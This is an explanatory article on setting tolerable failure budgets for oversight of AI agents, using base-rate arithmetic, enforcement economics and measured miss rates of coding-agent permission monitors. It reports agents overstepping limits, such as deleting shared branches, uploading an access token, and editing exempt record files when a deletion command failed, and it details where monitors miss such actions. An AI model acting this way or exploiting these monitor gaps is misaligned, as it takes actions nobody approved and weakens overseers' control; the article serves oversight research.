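# Tolerable failure budgets for AI oversight and how to set them

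## What is a failure budget for AI oversight?

A failure budget for AI oversight is a stated limit on how much undetected misbehaviour by AI systems, or loss from it, an organisation will accept for a given class of action over a set period. For example, a company might accept that its checks will miss up to fifteen unauthorised file deletions a month and one unauthorised payment a year. The term adapts "error budget", which software engineers use for outages. Organisations need failure budgets because AI systems now take far more actions than people can review, and the automated checks used instead miss some bad actions.

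### Agents, monitors and audits

The systems in question are agents. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as an AI model that decides for itself how to reach a goal. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. For example, an agent given the receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, extracts the vendor and amount, categorises the expense and files it in the company's system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

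An agent acts through tools, the programs and services it can operate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts each tool call as one action, which is also a convenient unit for a failure budget. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* explains that agents execute actions directly, so their real-time actions cause the incident, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it.

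Most misbehaviour in this setting is undramatic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from an internal log in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared code branches, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic put these down to overeagerness. An agent can also misjudge how much an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, or pursue a goal of its own, but misbehaviour counts the same whatever the motive.

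*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor as a second system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful. The monitor is usually another model, which gives each action a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a monitor that examines an agent's tool calls before they run. At Anthropic, it stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software.

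An audit is a slower and more expensive review of selected actions, by people or by a stronger system. The work involved is easy to underestimate. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and an auditor would have had to read a raw log of 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

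Reading only an agent's answer takes less work than reading its procedure, but it can miss the failure entirely. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within tolerance, so it passed. When the scientists read through the procedure, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to match the group's average.

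### Checking before and reviewing after

The auto mode monitor acts before harm occurs, while the biologists found harm after it had happened. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use this difference in timing to distinguish control from oversight. Control is operational, takes place before or during the action, and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. They call the two together "supervision". People ordinarily call both "oversight", and a failure budget has to cover both.

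A failure budget has to specify whether it counts failures to prevent an action or failures to detect it. If a monitor lets an action through in the morning and an auditor finds it in the afternoon, the action was detected but not prevented. Banks, for example, catch some fraudulent transfers as they happen and discover others later, in time to reverse them. Later discovery is good enough when someone can undo the damage at an acceptable cost, but it is much less useful against a leak of customer records. For most agent actions, the difference may be small. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, the researchers' model classified only 0.8% as irreversible, and a typical example was an email to a customer. At that rate, though, a fleet taking a million actions a month would take 8,000 irreversible ones.

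Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the precondition of all oversight, whenever it happens. For example, a reviewer cannot reverse a transfer that nobody noticed.

### The four rates, in one example

Suppose a company runs a fleet of agents that takes 1,000,000 actions a month. One action in 10,000 is misbehaviour. That share is the **base rate**, and it gives 100 bad actions a month. A monitor checks every action and lets 10% of the bad ones through, which is its **miss rate** (the false-negative rate). It also flags 0.4% of the harmless actions, its **false alarm rate** (the false-positive rate). The month then looks like this:

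| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 4,090 | about 995,910 | 1,000,000 |

The **undetected rate** is the share of all actions that are bad and missed. It equals the base rate times the miss rate, or 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, which is one action in 100,000. A failure budget caps this rate or the loss it causes. The false alarm rate in the example is realistic for at least one product, since Anthropic measured 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff. The miss rate is an assumed round number, because measured miss rates vary widely between tests.

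The surprising figure in the table is the share of alarms that are true. Only 90 of about 4,090 flags point at misbehaviour, which is 2.2%. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching every case of misbehaviour would therefore barely raise the share of flags that are true, to 100 in 4,100, or 2.4%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth instead would raise that share to about 18%.

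Computer security faced this problem long before there were AI agents to monitor. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with two intrusions a day and 1,000,000 daily audit records, which he grouped into 100,000 events. A detector that raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on a detector in practice is how well it avoids false alarms. His inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion is not very sensitive to them.

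He also worried about how false alarms affect the people who respond to them. There were no experiments on security staff, so he used studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, and judged that most people would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. In the fleet's case, nearly 98% of alerts are false.

The same arithmetic makes benchmark results hard to apply to deployment. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark designed to study it. If the fleet's monitor had the same miss and false alarm rates on a test set where half the actions were bad, more than 99% of its flags would be correct.

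### The error budget in software operations

The error budget is a standard tool in site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping large online services running. The team sets a service level objective, the share of requests that the service should handle successfully, and the budget is one minus that objective. In the example in *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service with a 99.9% objective that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all changes and releases, except the most urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its objective. The team must also hold a formal review if a single incident uses more than a fifth of the four-week budget.

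Google's *Embracing Risk* gives two reasons for planning to allow some failure. First, the next increment of reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the last, and users on imperfect phones and networks will not notice it. Second, developers earn credit for shipping new features and reliability engineers earn it for preventing outages, so the two groups disagree over every release. An agreed budget gives them the same number to argue from. Developers may take risks while some of the budget remains, and they have their own reasons to slow down when it runs low.

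Much of this applies to agents. A fleet whose rate of undetected misbehaviour is 0.001% meets the equivalent of a 99.999% objective, the strictest level in Google's own examples. That comparison makes the fleet look better than it is, because missed misbehaviour varies far more than failed requests do. Google's chapter contrasts a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and notes that the second fault could justify taking the whole service down. The corresponding step for agents is to set a separate budget for each severity class, a group of actions with similar reversibility and worst plausible harm. Botched scratch files and leaked credentials would then count against different budgets.

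The analogy fails on measurement. Google compares its objective with actual uptime, as measured by "a neutral third party: our monitoring system". A failed request leaves an error in the log, and if the log misses it, a user is likely to complain. In AI oversight, the failures that count against the budget are by definition the ones the monitor missed, so the monitor can't also be used to count them.

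Suppose the fleet's monitor deteriorates and its miss rate climbs from 10% to 50%. Missed actions rise from 10 a month to 50, while caught ones fall from 90 to 50, so a manager who tracks only detected misbehaviour would see an apparent improvement. A rule that halts deployment when detections get too high would become less likely to trigger, even though more misbehaviour was getting through. Thurgood's policy requires a team to work on reliability if miscategorised errors, which were never charged to the budget, turn out to have hidden a breach. Such errors are occasional in a web service, but with agents every failure that belongs in the budget starts out uncharged because the monitor missed it.

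Manually reviewing the unflagged actions helps little at these rates. An auditor who sampled 1,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten bad ones. A failure budget for agents therefore relies on an estimate of failures rather than the count used for an error budget.

### The cost of checking and the cost of missing

"Budget" has two meanings in this field. The **audit budget** is the amount of review an organisation can carry out. Pramod and colleagues formalise it as a cap on the share of harmless transcripts that a monitor may flag, and look for the monitor that catches the most under that cap. The **failure budget** concerns what gets past the checks. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents, with a risk budget for the expected impact of failures, a human-attention budget for review, approval and incident response,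 and a third budget for money and computing.

A limited budget for audits can increase the number of bad actions that get through. If an audit of one flag takes 15 minutes, the fleet's 4,090 flags need more than 1,000 hours a month, or six to seven full-time reviewers. Say the company pays for only 1,000 audits, picks them at random from the flags, and lets the remaining flagged actions stand. The auditors will then see about 22 of the 90 bad actions that the monitor caught. The other 68 go through along with the 10 that the monitor missed, so the whole arrangement has a miss rate of 78%, compared with 10% for the monitor alone. Auditing the flags with the highest scores first would catch more bad actions than picking at random. How many more depends on how well the scores separate bad actions from harmless ones.

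A monitor that blocks whatever it flags moves the burden of false alarms away from reviewers. In Anthropic's design, a blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task, and a person steps in only after repeated blocks. A false alarm therefore typically leads to one retry and takes no reviewer's time, though the monitor still has the same ten misses.

### Budgets that nobody has stated

An organisation has a failure budget even if it has never discussed one. Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes services with monitoring but no formal objective as having "an unspoken goal of 100% uptime", but those services still go down. Similarly, a company that says it has zero tolerance for agent misbehaviour but runs the monitor in the example is accepting ten undetected bad actions a month. It set that figure when it chose the monitor, the threshold and the number of reviewers, even if nobody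 calculated it. Having a person approve every action would not eliminate failures, because people miss things too. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

According to Google's chapter, teams that work without a numerical budget usually settle on an informal balance between risk and effort, and can rarely prove that it reflects anything beyond the negotiating skills of the engineers involved. The same suspicion seems fair for AI agents, where the people who bear the losses may also have had no part in the negotiation.

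Anyone who writes the number down must also choose whether it is an average or a ceiling. The fleet averages ten missed bad actions a month. If the misses are independent, they follow a Poisson distribution, and a ceiling of ten would be exceeded in about four months out of ten even when nothing had gone wrong. A ceiling of fifteen would be exceeded in about one month in twenty. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because copies of one model watched by one monitor can all fail for the same reason, and the bad months are then much worse than under a Poisson distribution. Safety engineers in other industries decide in advance what level of risk permits a system to run, and call this rule a risk acceptance criterion. For the fleet, the rule would have to state the ceiling, the period, the class of action and how often a breach is tolerable.

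## How much checking is worth its cost?

Economists worked out a method for setting a tolerable rate of failure in the 1960s, when they began to study crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, asked "how many offenses should be permitted". His answer was the number that makes the total loss to society smallest. In his own symbols, that loss is

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

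O is the number of offences and D is the damage they do. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with p, the probability that an offence ends in a conviction. The last term is the cost of punishment, where f is the size of the punishment and b converts the offender's suffering into a cost to society. Becker's b and f do not stand for base rates or false alarms. A government could prevent most crime by raising p close to 1, but each increase takes more police and courts. Past some point, a further increase costs more than the damage it prevents, so the best number of offences is usually above zero. The best p also rises with the harm an offence does, and Becker concluded that police should solve a larger share of murders than of petty thefts.

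An AI agent pays no fines, so only the damage and the cost of catching it still apply. The calculations below also assume a fixed base rate, so they leave out deterrence.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, turned this into a working rule for an enforcement agency. To minimise the sum of damage and enforcement costs, the agency should expand until the marginal return equals the marginal cost. At that scale, society avoids both "spending two dollars to save itself one dollar" and leaving unspent a dollar that would have saved more.

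Stigler's example of counterfeiting shows why the word "marginal" matters. In fiscal 1967 the American public lost about $1.66 million to counterfeit money, and the Secret Service spent perhaps $8.5 million suppressing it. These totals don't show whether the spending was wasteful, because the losses might have been far larger without it. Stigler's test was whether one more dollar of enforcement would cut the counterfeit money in circulation by a dollar.

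He was also unimpressed by agencies that reported how much work they had done. In fiscal 1966 the Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants for mislabelled furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. That is about $100 an inspection and $6,000 a case. Whether the money was well spent depends on how much harm a typical case did, and the commission had no figure for that. A company that reports only how many agent actions it audited and how many incidents it found also leaves out how much harm a typical incident did.

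### The marginal rule for audits

Suppose an organisation ranks its agents' actions from most to least suspicious and audits its way down the list. An audit costs c. The next action on the list has a chance h of being bad, and a bad action that gets through does damage V on average. If the audit never errs and comes in time to prevent the damage, it saves hV on average. The organisation should therefore carry on while hV is greater than c, and stop where

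hV = c.

The value of h falls further down the list, so each audit saves less than the one before. Dividing c by h gives the break-even loss, which is the damage an average miss must do for an audit at that point to pay for itself. The failure budget that results from this calculation is the number of bad actions expected below the stopping point.

In the fleet of agents described earlier, the monitor leaves about 995,910 actions a month unflagged, and ten of them are bad. Auditing unflagged actions at random finds one of these misses about once in 100,000 audits. At $2 an audit, finding one costs about $200,000, so random audits pay for themselves only if the average miss does that much damage.

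Each miss costs less to find if auditors know where misses are likely to be. Suppose the most suspicious 1% of unflagged actions hold half the misses. Auditing those 10,000 actions costs $20,000 and finds five bad ones, so the break-even loss falls to $4,000.

| Actions audited | Number a month | Bad actions among them | Cost at $2 each | Break-even loss per bad action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 4,090 | 90 | $8,180 | about $90 |
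| Most suspicious 1% of the unflagged | about 10,000 | 5 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| All other unflagged actions | about 986,000 | 5 | $1,972,000 | about $394,000 |

In the first row, a flagged action goes ahead unless an auditor stops it. If an average miss costs $10,000, the company should audit the first two groups and leave the third alone. Its failure budget is then five undetected bad actions a month, with an expected loss of $50,000. If an average miss costs $500, only the flagged actions are worth auditing and the budget is ten. For a class of actions with the same rates but a loss of $500,000 per miss, auditing everything would be worth the cost. This is the economic reason for giving each severity class its own budget.

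These figures are optimistic because they assume a $2 audit, which buys a pass by a stronger model or two minutes of a reviewer who costs $60 an hour. The 15-minute human audit assumed earlier would cost $15, which raises the break-even loss to about $1.5 million for random audits and $30,000 for targeted ones. Following up each find also costs money. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1992) separates fixed enforcement costs from those that rise with the number of offenders, and shows that the best probability of detection depends on both. If investigating a bad action costs $500, the break-even loss for targeted $2 audits becomes $4,500.

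Auditors miss some bad actions. If they caught only 13.6% of them, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the targeted break-even would rise from $4,000 to about $29,000. Auditors can also reverse sound actions by mistake. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that human review of a machine-read field pays only if the chance of an error exceeds r + c/V, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review. In a random audit of the fleet, the chance of an error is one in 100,000. If wrongly reversing a sound action costs as much as missing a bad one, a reviewer who reverses one sound action in 100,000 would cancel the whole benefit, and random audits would lose money however large V was.

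### How well can audits be targeted?

The $4,000 figure depends on a ranking that finds misses fifty times as often as random selection would. That is a demanding assumption, because the monitor has already scored these actions as harmless and its score may be a poor guide to which of them are bad. If the top 1% held only 5% of the misses, the break-even loss would be $40,000.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much checking a ranking can save in a different setting. The study ran six document tasks from financial services on four models and scored 5,093 pieces of output. When a tool gave no indication of its confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping any output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they could check 49% of the output and still keep the remaining errors to 1% of the output, a limit met in 17 of 20 configurations. On summaries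 of real filings, the stated confidence was barely better than chance. The study is small, and its tools were wrong about one time in twenty, far more often than the fleet. Even so, the study's halving of the work is much smaller than the hundredfold reduction in the example.

Ahuja also found that choosing the cut-off after the errors were known understated the amount of review needed by a factor of about 2.7. A ranking tested on past incidents will probably do worse on future ones.

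A good ranking helps only if reviewers use it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which a Claude model reviewed drafts written by AI. The prompt said that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error would waste ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing when the chance of an error was above 4.5%. At a stated error rate of 2%, the model checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 5% it checked every line in just over half. It switched from no checking to full checking at about the right error rate, but it almost never checked only part of a draft, even though partial checks were worth something. An organisation that wants its reviewers to stop partway down a list should probably set the stopping point itself.

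Random audits of unflagged actions are worth their cost mainly for the information they provide. If a miss costs $10,000, each $2 audit prevents about ten cents of damage on average, so the information must be worth at least $1.90 to justify the audit. Targeted audits can't provide the same information because they check only the actions ranked as risky, and so never reveal a kind of failure that the ranking rates as safe.

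### False alarms, delay and lost work

Stigler complained that enforcement agencies ignore the costs they impose on others. He counted acquitted defendants' legal expenses as part of the cost of enforcement and thought the state should in principle repay them. Oversight of AI agents imposes a similar burden when a monitor blocks harmless work or a reviewer delays it.

Suppose the company lowers the monitor's threshold and catches five of the ten misses, but the false alarm rate doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%. That adds 4,000 false alarms a month. If each one wastes $5 of work, the change costs $20,000 and the break-even loss is $4,000 per miss, the same as for the targeted audits. A company that counted only audit spending would miss this cost.

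McKenzie's *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* argues that businesses should tolerate some payment fraud because preventing all of it would cost too much. McKenzie, who worked at the payments company Stripe, estimates that stolen card credentials cost $10 billion to $20 billion a year, which merchants mostly absorb as a business expense, like rent. A director of fraud who set a target of zero would be as misguided as a director of marketing who wanted to spend nothing. Every check also affects honest customers. Each extra field on a checkout form loses some sales, while letting people buy without an account increases both sales and fraud.

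How much fraud a merchant should accept depends on its profit margin. McKenzie observes that sellers of games, streaming and software, with margins often above 90%, tolerate far more fraud than sellers of phones and consoles, who may hold a first order until they have spoken to the buyer. A little algebra shows why. Let g be the margin as a share of the price, and x the chance that an order is fraudulent. An honest order earns g, and a fraudulent one loses the cost of the goods, 1 − g. Accepting the order pays if (1 − x)g > x(1 − g), which simplifies to x < g. A seller with a 90% margin can accept an order that is 80% likely to be fraudulent, while a seller with a 10% margin should refuse anything above 10%. (This ignores chargeback fees and the patience of the card networks.)

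For an AI agent, the equivalent of a merchant's cost of goods is the damage from a bad action, which has no fixed relation to what a good action earns. If a harmless action is worth $5 and a bad one costs $5,000, the company should let an action through only when the chance that it is bad is below about one in 1,000. Merchants with high margins can tolerate more fraud because a stolen download costs them almost nothing, but high profits don't justify the same tolerance at an AI company whose agents' mistakes are expensive.

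The cost of delay is harder to estimate because delay grows faster than the amount of checking. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treated the review of AI output as a queue for scarce human attention. If ρ is the share of reviewers' time in use, the average wait grows in proportion to ρ/(1 − ρ). At 15 minutes an audit, the fleet's 4,090 flags would keep eight full-time reviewers busy for 80% of their time. Adding about 770 audits would raise that to 95% and make the average wait nearly five times as long. Each extra audit would cost $15 and also lengthen the average wait for the other flagged actions.

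In the same model, each extra hour spent on one item removes fewer errors than the last, and some errors remain however long the review lasts. Bartolucci and Vivo also found that a reviewer who minimises total cost checks less when the queue is long, approving low-risk and medium-risk drafts without reading them. A company can therefore exceed its failure budget in a busy month even though its reviewers are acting sensibly.

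### The moral objection to planned tolerance

A company that accepts five undetected bad actions a month is knowingly letting some people suffer losses it could have prevented, because preventing them costs too much. Most people would say an employee was wrong to watch a theft and do nothing because stopping it was too much trouble, and making that decision a month in advance is not obviously better. The people who suffer the losses had no say in the decision, and the savings go to someone else. Once the company writes the number down, others may also read it as permission. Many aid donors take this view of fraud and declare zero tolerance.

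Some evidence supports the worry about permission. McKenzie's *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes* describes years of fraud against social programmes in Minnesota. A lawyer for some of the defendants told the *New York Times* that "no one was doing anything about the red flags", and said his clients thought the state tacitly allowed what they did.

Becker's formula gives another reason for the objection, because it measures damage as the victim's harm minus the offender's gain. Stigler rejected this subtraction, asking what evidence there was that society values the pleasure someone gets from murder, rape or arson. The marginal rule works just as well without counting that gain.

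The best reply to the objection is that planning for a rate of failures does not excuse any particular failure. In the words of a commentary published by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, "No amount of fraud is acceptable, yet no company can stop all fraud." Because some failures will get through, the budget sets how much checking to do before anyone knows which actions are bad. Once a bad action comes to light, the company should stop it, repair the damage, tell whoever lost by it and fix the cause, whether it is the first that month or the fiftieth. IRMI's example is a driver who fills his own truck once a week on the company's fuel card and has taken $50,000 after 22 years. Auditing every tank of fuel would not be sensible, but a firm that caught him would not excuse the theft because it fell within the budget.

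This also answers part of the worry about permission. Minnesota had not published an allowance, and by the lawyer's account, his clients drew their conclusion from red flags that nobody followed up. A state with a strict written policy could have given them the same impression by ignoring red flags. Nobody should be entitled to use an allowance for misbehaviour the way software teams use an error budget.

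The reply is much weaker on the question of who bears the losses. Payment fraud is unusually fair in this respect. When a thief uses a stolen card in the United States, the cardholder suffers the first loss, but regulation and the card networks' rules pass it to the bank, then to the payment processor and usually on to the merchant. The merchant chose how strictly to screen orders, so it bears the losses from its own choice. People whom an AI agent harms may have no similar way to pass on their losses. McKenzie concedes that firms can "spend other people's risk budgets" and sees a role for regulation there.

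In the fleet's case, suppose a miss does $20,000 of damage but the company bears only $2,000 of it. Targeted audits are worth buying when a miss costs more than $4,000, so here they would save money overall but lose money for the company. If the company sets its failure budget by its own losses alone, the budget will therefore allow too many misses.

However, more checking by every firm does not always help. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms' agents divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, raising the risk of a loss that hits all firms together. Each firm ignores its own contribution to that risk, which suggests that firms will check too little. But when every firm checks more, wages rise and useful work by agents becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit. In the model, extra checking can leave people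 better or worse off, whereas moving a little spending from AI capacity to checking makes them better off. The model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, but it suggests that a regulator should care where the money for checking comes from.

Compensation cannot make up for the failures in the budget, because these are misbehaviour the company does not find, and it can only repay victims it knows about. Unless those victims notice the harm themselves, they won't know whom to ask for compensation.

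### What the rule assumes about losses

The marginal rule treats V as an ordinary average, so it gives no answer unless losses have an upper limit. Even with a limit, the answer can depend entirely on a guess about the rarest event. If one miss in a thousand cost $1 billion, that alone would add $1 million to the average cost of a miss, and even random audits at $200,000 per find would be well worth paying for.

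It also treats misses as independent of each other. Becker made the same assumption in his punishment term, which he wrote for "a fairly large number of independent offenses". Ten misses every month and 120 misses in a single month give the same yearly average, but the second pattern can do more harm. Stigler similarly thought that a theft of $1,000 hurts more than twice as much as one of $500. Shared weaknesses can also hide the problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that when AI checks AI, measured verification can hold steady while real protection declines.

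Finally, applying the rule requires knowing the size of the loss. Stigler proposed valuing the loss from a mislabelled textile at what the buyer would have paid to avoid the deception, and a company could ask customers a similar question about a leak of their records. The chance h is harder to estimate because it depends on the monitor's true miss rate. If the fleet's monitor missed 50% of bad actions instead of 10%, the break-even loss for random audits would fall from $200,000 to $40,000, and a company that still assumed 10% would reject some audits that were worth their cost.

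## What do checks on AI agents catch and miss today?

The most complete published figures for a monitor in everyday use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a model rather than a person approves the agent's actions. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on a small set of real actions. In other tests of auto mode, miss rates ranged from about 6% to 81%, mostly because the tests defined misbehaviour differently.

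### How auto mode decides

Claude Code allows many actions without sending them to the monitor. It always allows reading and searching, and it allows edits to files inside the project because a developer can undo those through version control. The monitor checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

In the first stage, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a one-word answer on whether to allow the action, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If the model allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary from the model so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

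| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only reverse a block, so it removes false alarms and adds misses. In the fleet that takes a million actions a month, 100 of them bad, the first stage alone would raise about 85,000 false alarms and miss about seven bad actions. Both stages together would raise 4,000 false alarms and miss 17. The second stage thus avoids about 7,800 false alarms for each miss it adds. If a false alarm wastes $5 of work, the second stage is worth using as long as an average miss costs less than about $39,000. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because auto mode had to spare users the interruptions that lead them to switch off permission checks altogether. It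 also tried rewording the monitor's instructions to catch more, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17% is a rough estimate based on about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. For the fleet, that means nine to 30 undetected bad actions a month. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for bias in the sample. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out bad actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a monitor to catch, the true miss rate is higher.

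In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the dangerous part of the action but accepted something that looked like user approval without checking whether it covered that much damage. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

Anthropic said that whether 17% is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. It is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. Anthropic meant it for the first group and for tasks where careful approval is not worth the effort, and advised against using it to replace human review on high-stakes infrastructure. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions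 on every plan, so it also reaches people who used to approve each action themselves. The case for it now depends on how well they reviewed those actions.

### How well do people check?

People who face a long run of approval requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve almost everything when only one action in 10,000 is bad. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is stronger evidence, although people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another. Many users also avoid the requests entirely, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

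The best evidence on fatigue is the experiment with 1,053 paid testers mentioned earlier. A research vendor had them work on code in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. They blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% (937) of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

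Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, and the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that adds a tired human approver behind a monitor should not expect the approver to catch much more.

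Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product, and the design probably favours the monitor. The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have clicked through more readily than developers would at work. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's misses on real actions were mostly errors about consent. The comparison also counts only catches, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The drop from 17% to 5% is stronger evidence because it compares people with people, though those who got through 50 requests may have clicked through quickly from the start.

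Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

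### Results from deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test a monitor. Anthropic then gave the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo retested it. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This suggests that the monitor improved generally, rather than only on particular attacks.

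The 7% miss rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, as Anthropic warns, because it depends on how hard the attackers make the test. If Apollo had kept only the attacks that worked, the miss rate would have been 100%. The monitor missed fewer deliberate attacks than well-meant mistakes. A likely reason is that sending passwords to a stranger looks wrong whatever the user asked for, while a monitor has to know whose files are being deleted to see that deleting a colleague's old files is wrong.

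### Why one test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for that second kind of mistake. Its 128 prompts gave Claude Code routine tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stale files. Some prompts named the exact target, while others gave only a description such as "the stale jobs". Other people's jobs and files were stored alongside the user's. The agent took 142 actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed, and auto mode let 115 (81%) through.

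Part of the problem was that the monitor did not check every action. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a file or cancelling a job, it often edited the project file that kept the records. Auto mode exempts such edits from checks, and they made up 51 of the 115 misses. Among the actions it did check, the monitor blocked 27 of 91 bad ones (30%) and 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%), which is no better than chance. Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

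In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a more specific explanation for the misses. They ran the same tasks in November 2026 on newer versions of Claude Code and on two rivals, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three monitors missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the bad actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 bad actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, while the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files.

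The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and had the monitors judge the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

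Claude Code's miss rates of 67% here and 54% in the original run are for the same 24 actions. Its monitor missed 13 of them in the original run, and 10 and 16 in two replays, so a single run on a sample this small can easily give a misleading rate.

Stronger models did not solve the problem. With them, Codex's monitor missed 82 of 84 cases, up from 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

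It is debatable whether these count as the monitor's failures. A monitor can't enforce a rule it wasn't given, and a new employee given the same request might have made the same mistake. But Anthropic instructs its monitor to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, and by that standard the monitor should have blocked many of these actions. Blame matters less for a failure budget, because the colleague's files are lost either way.

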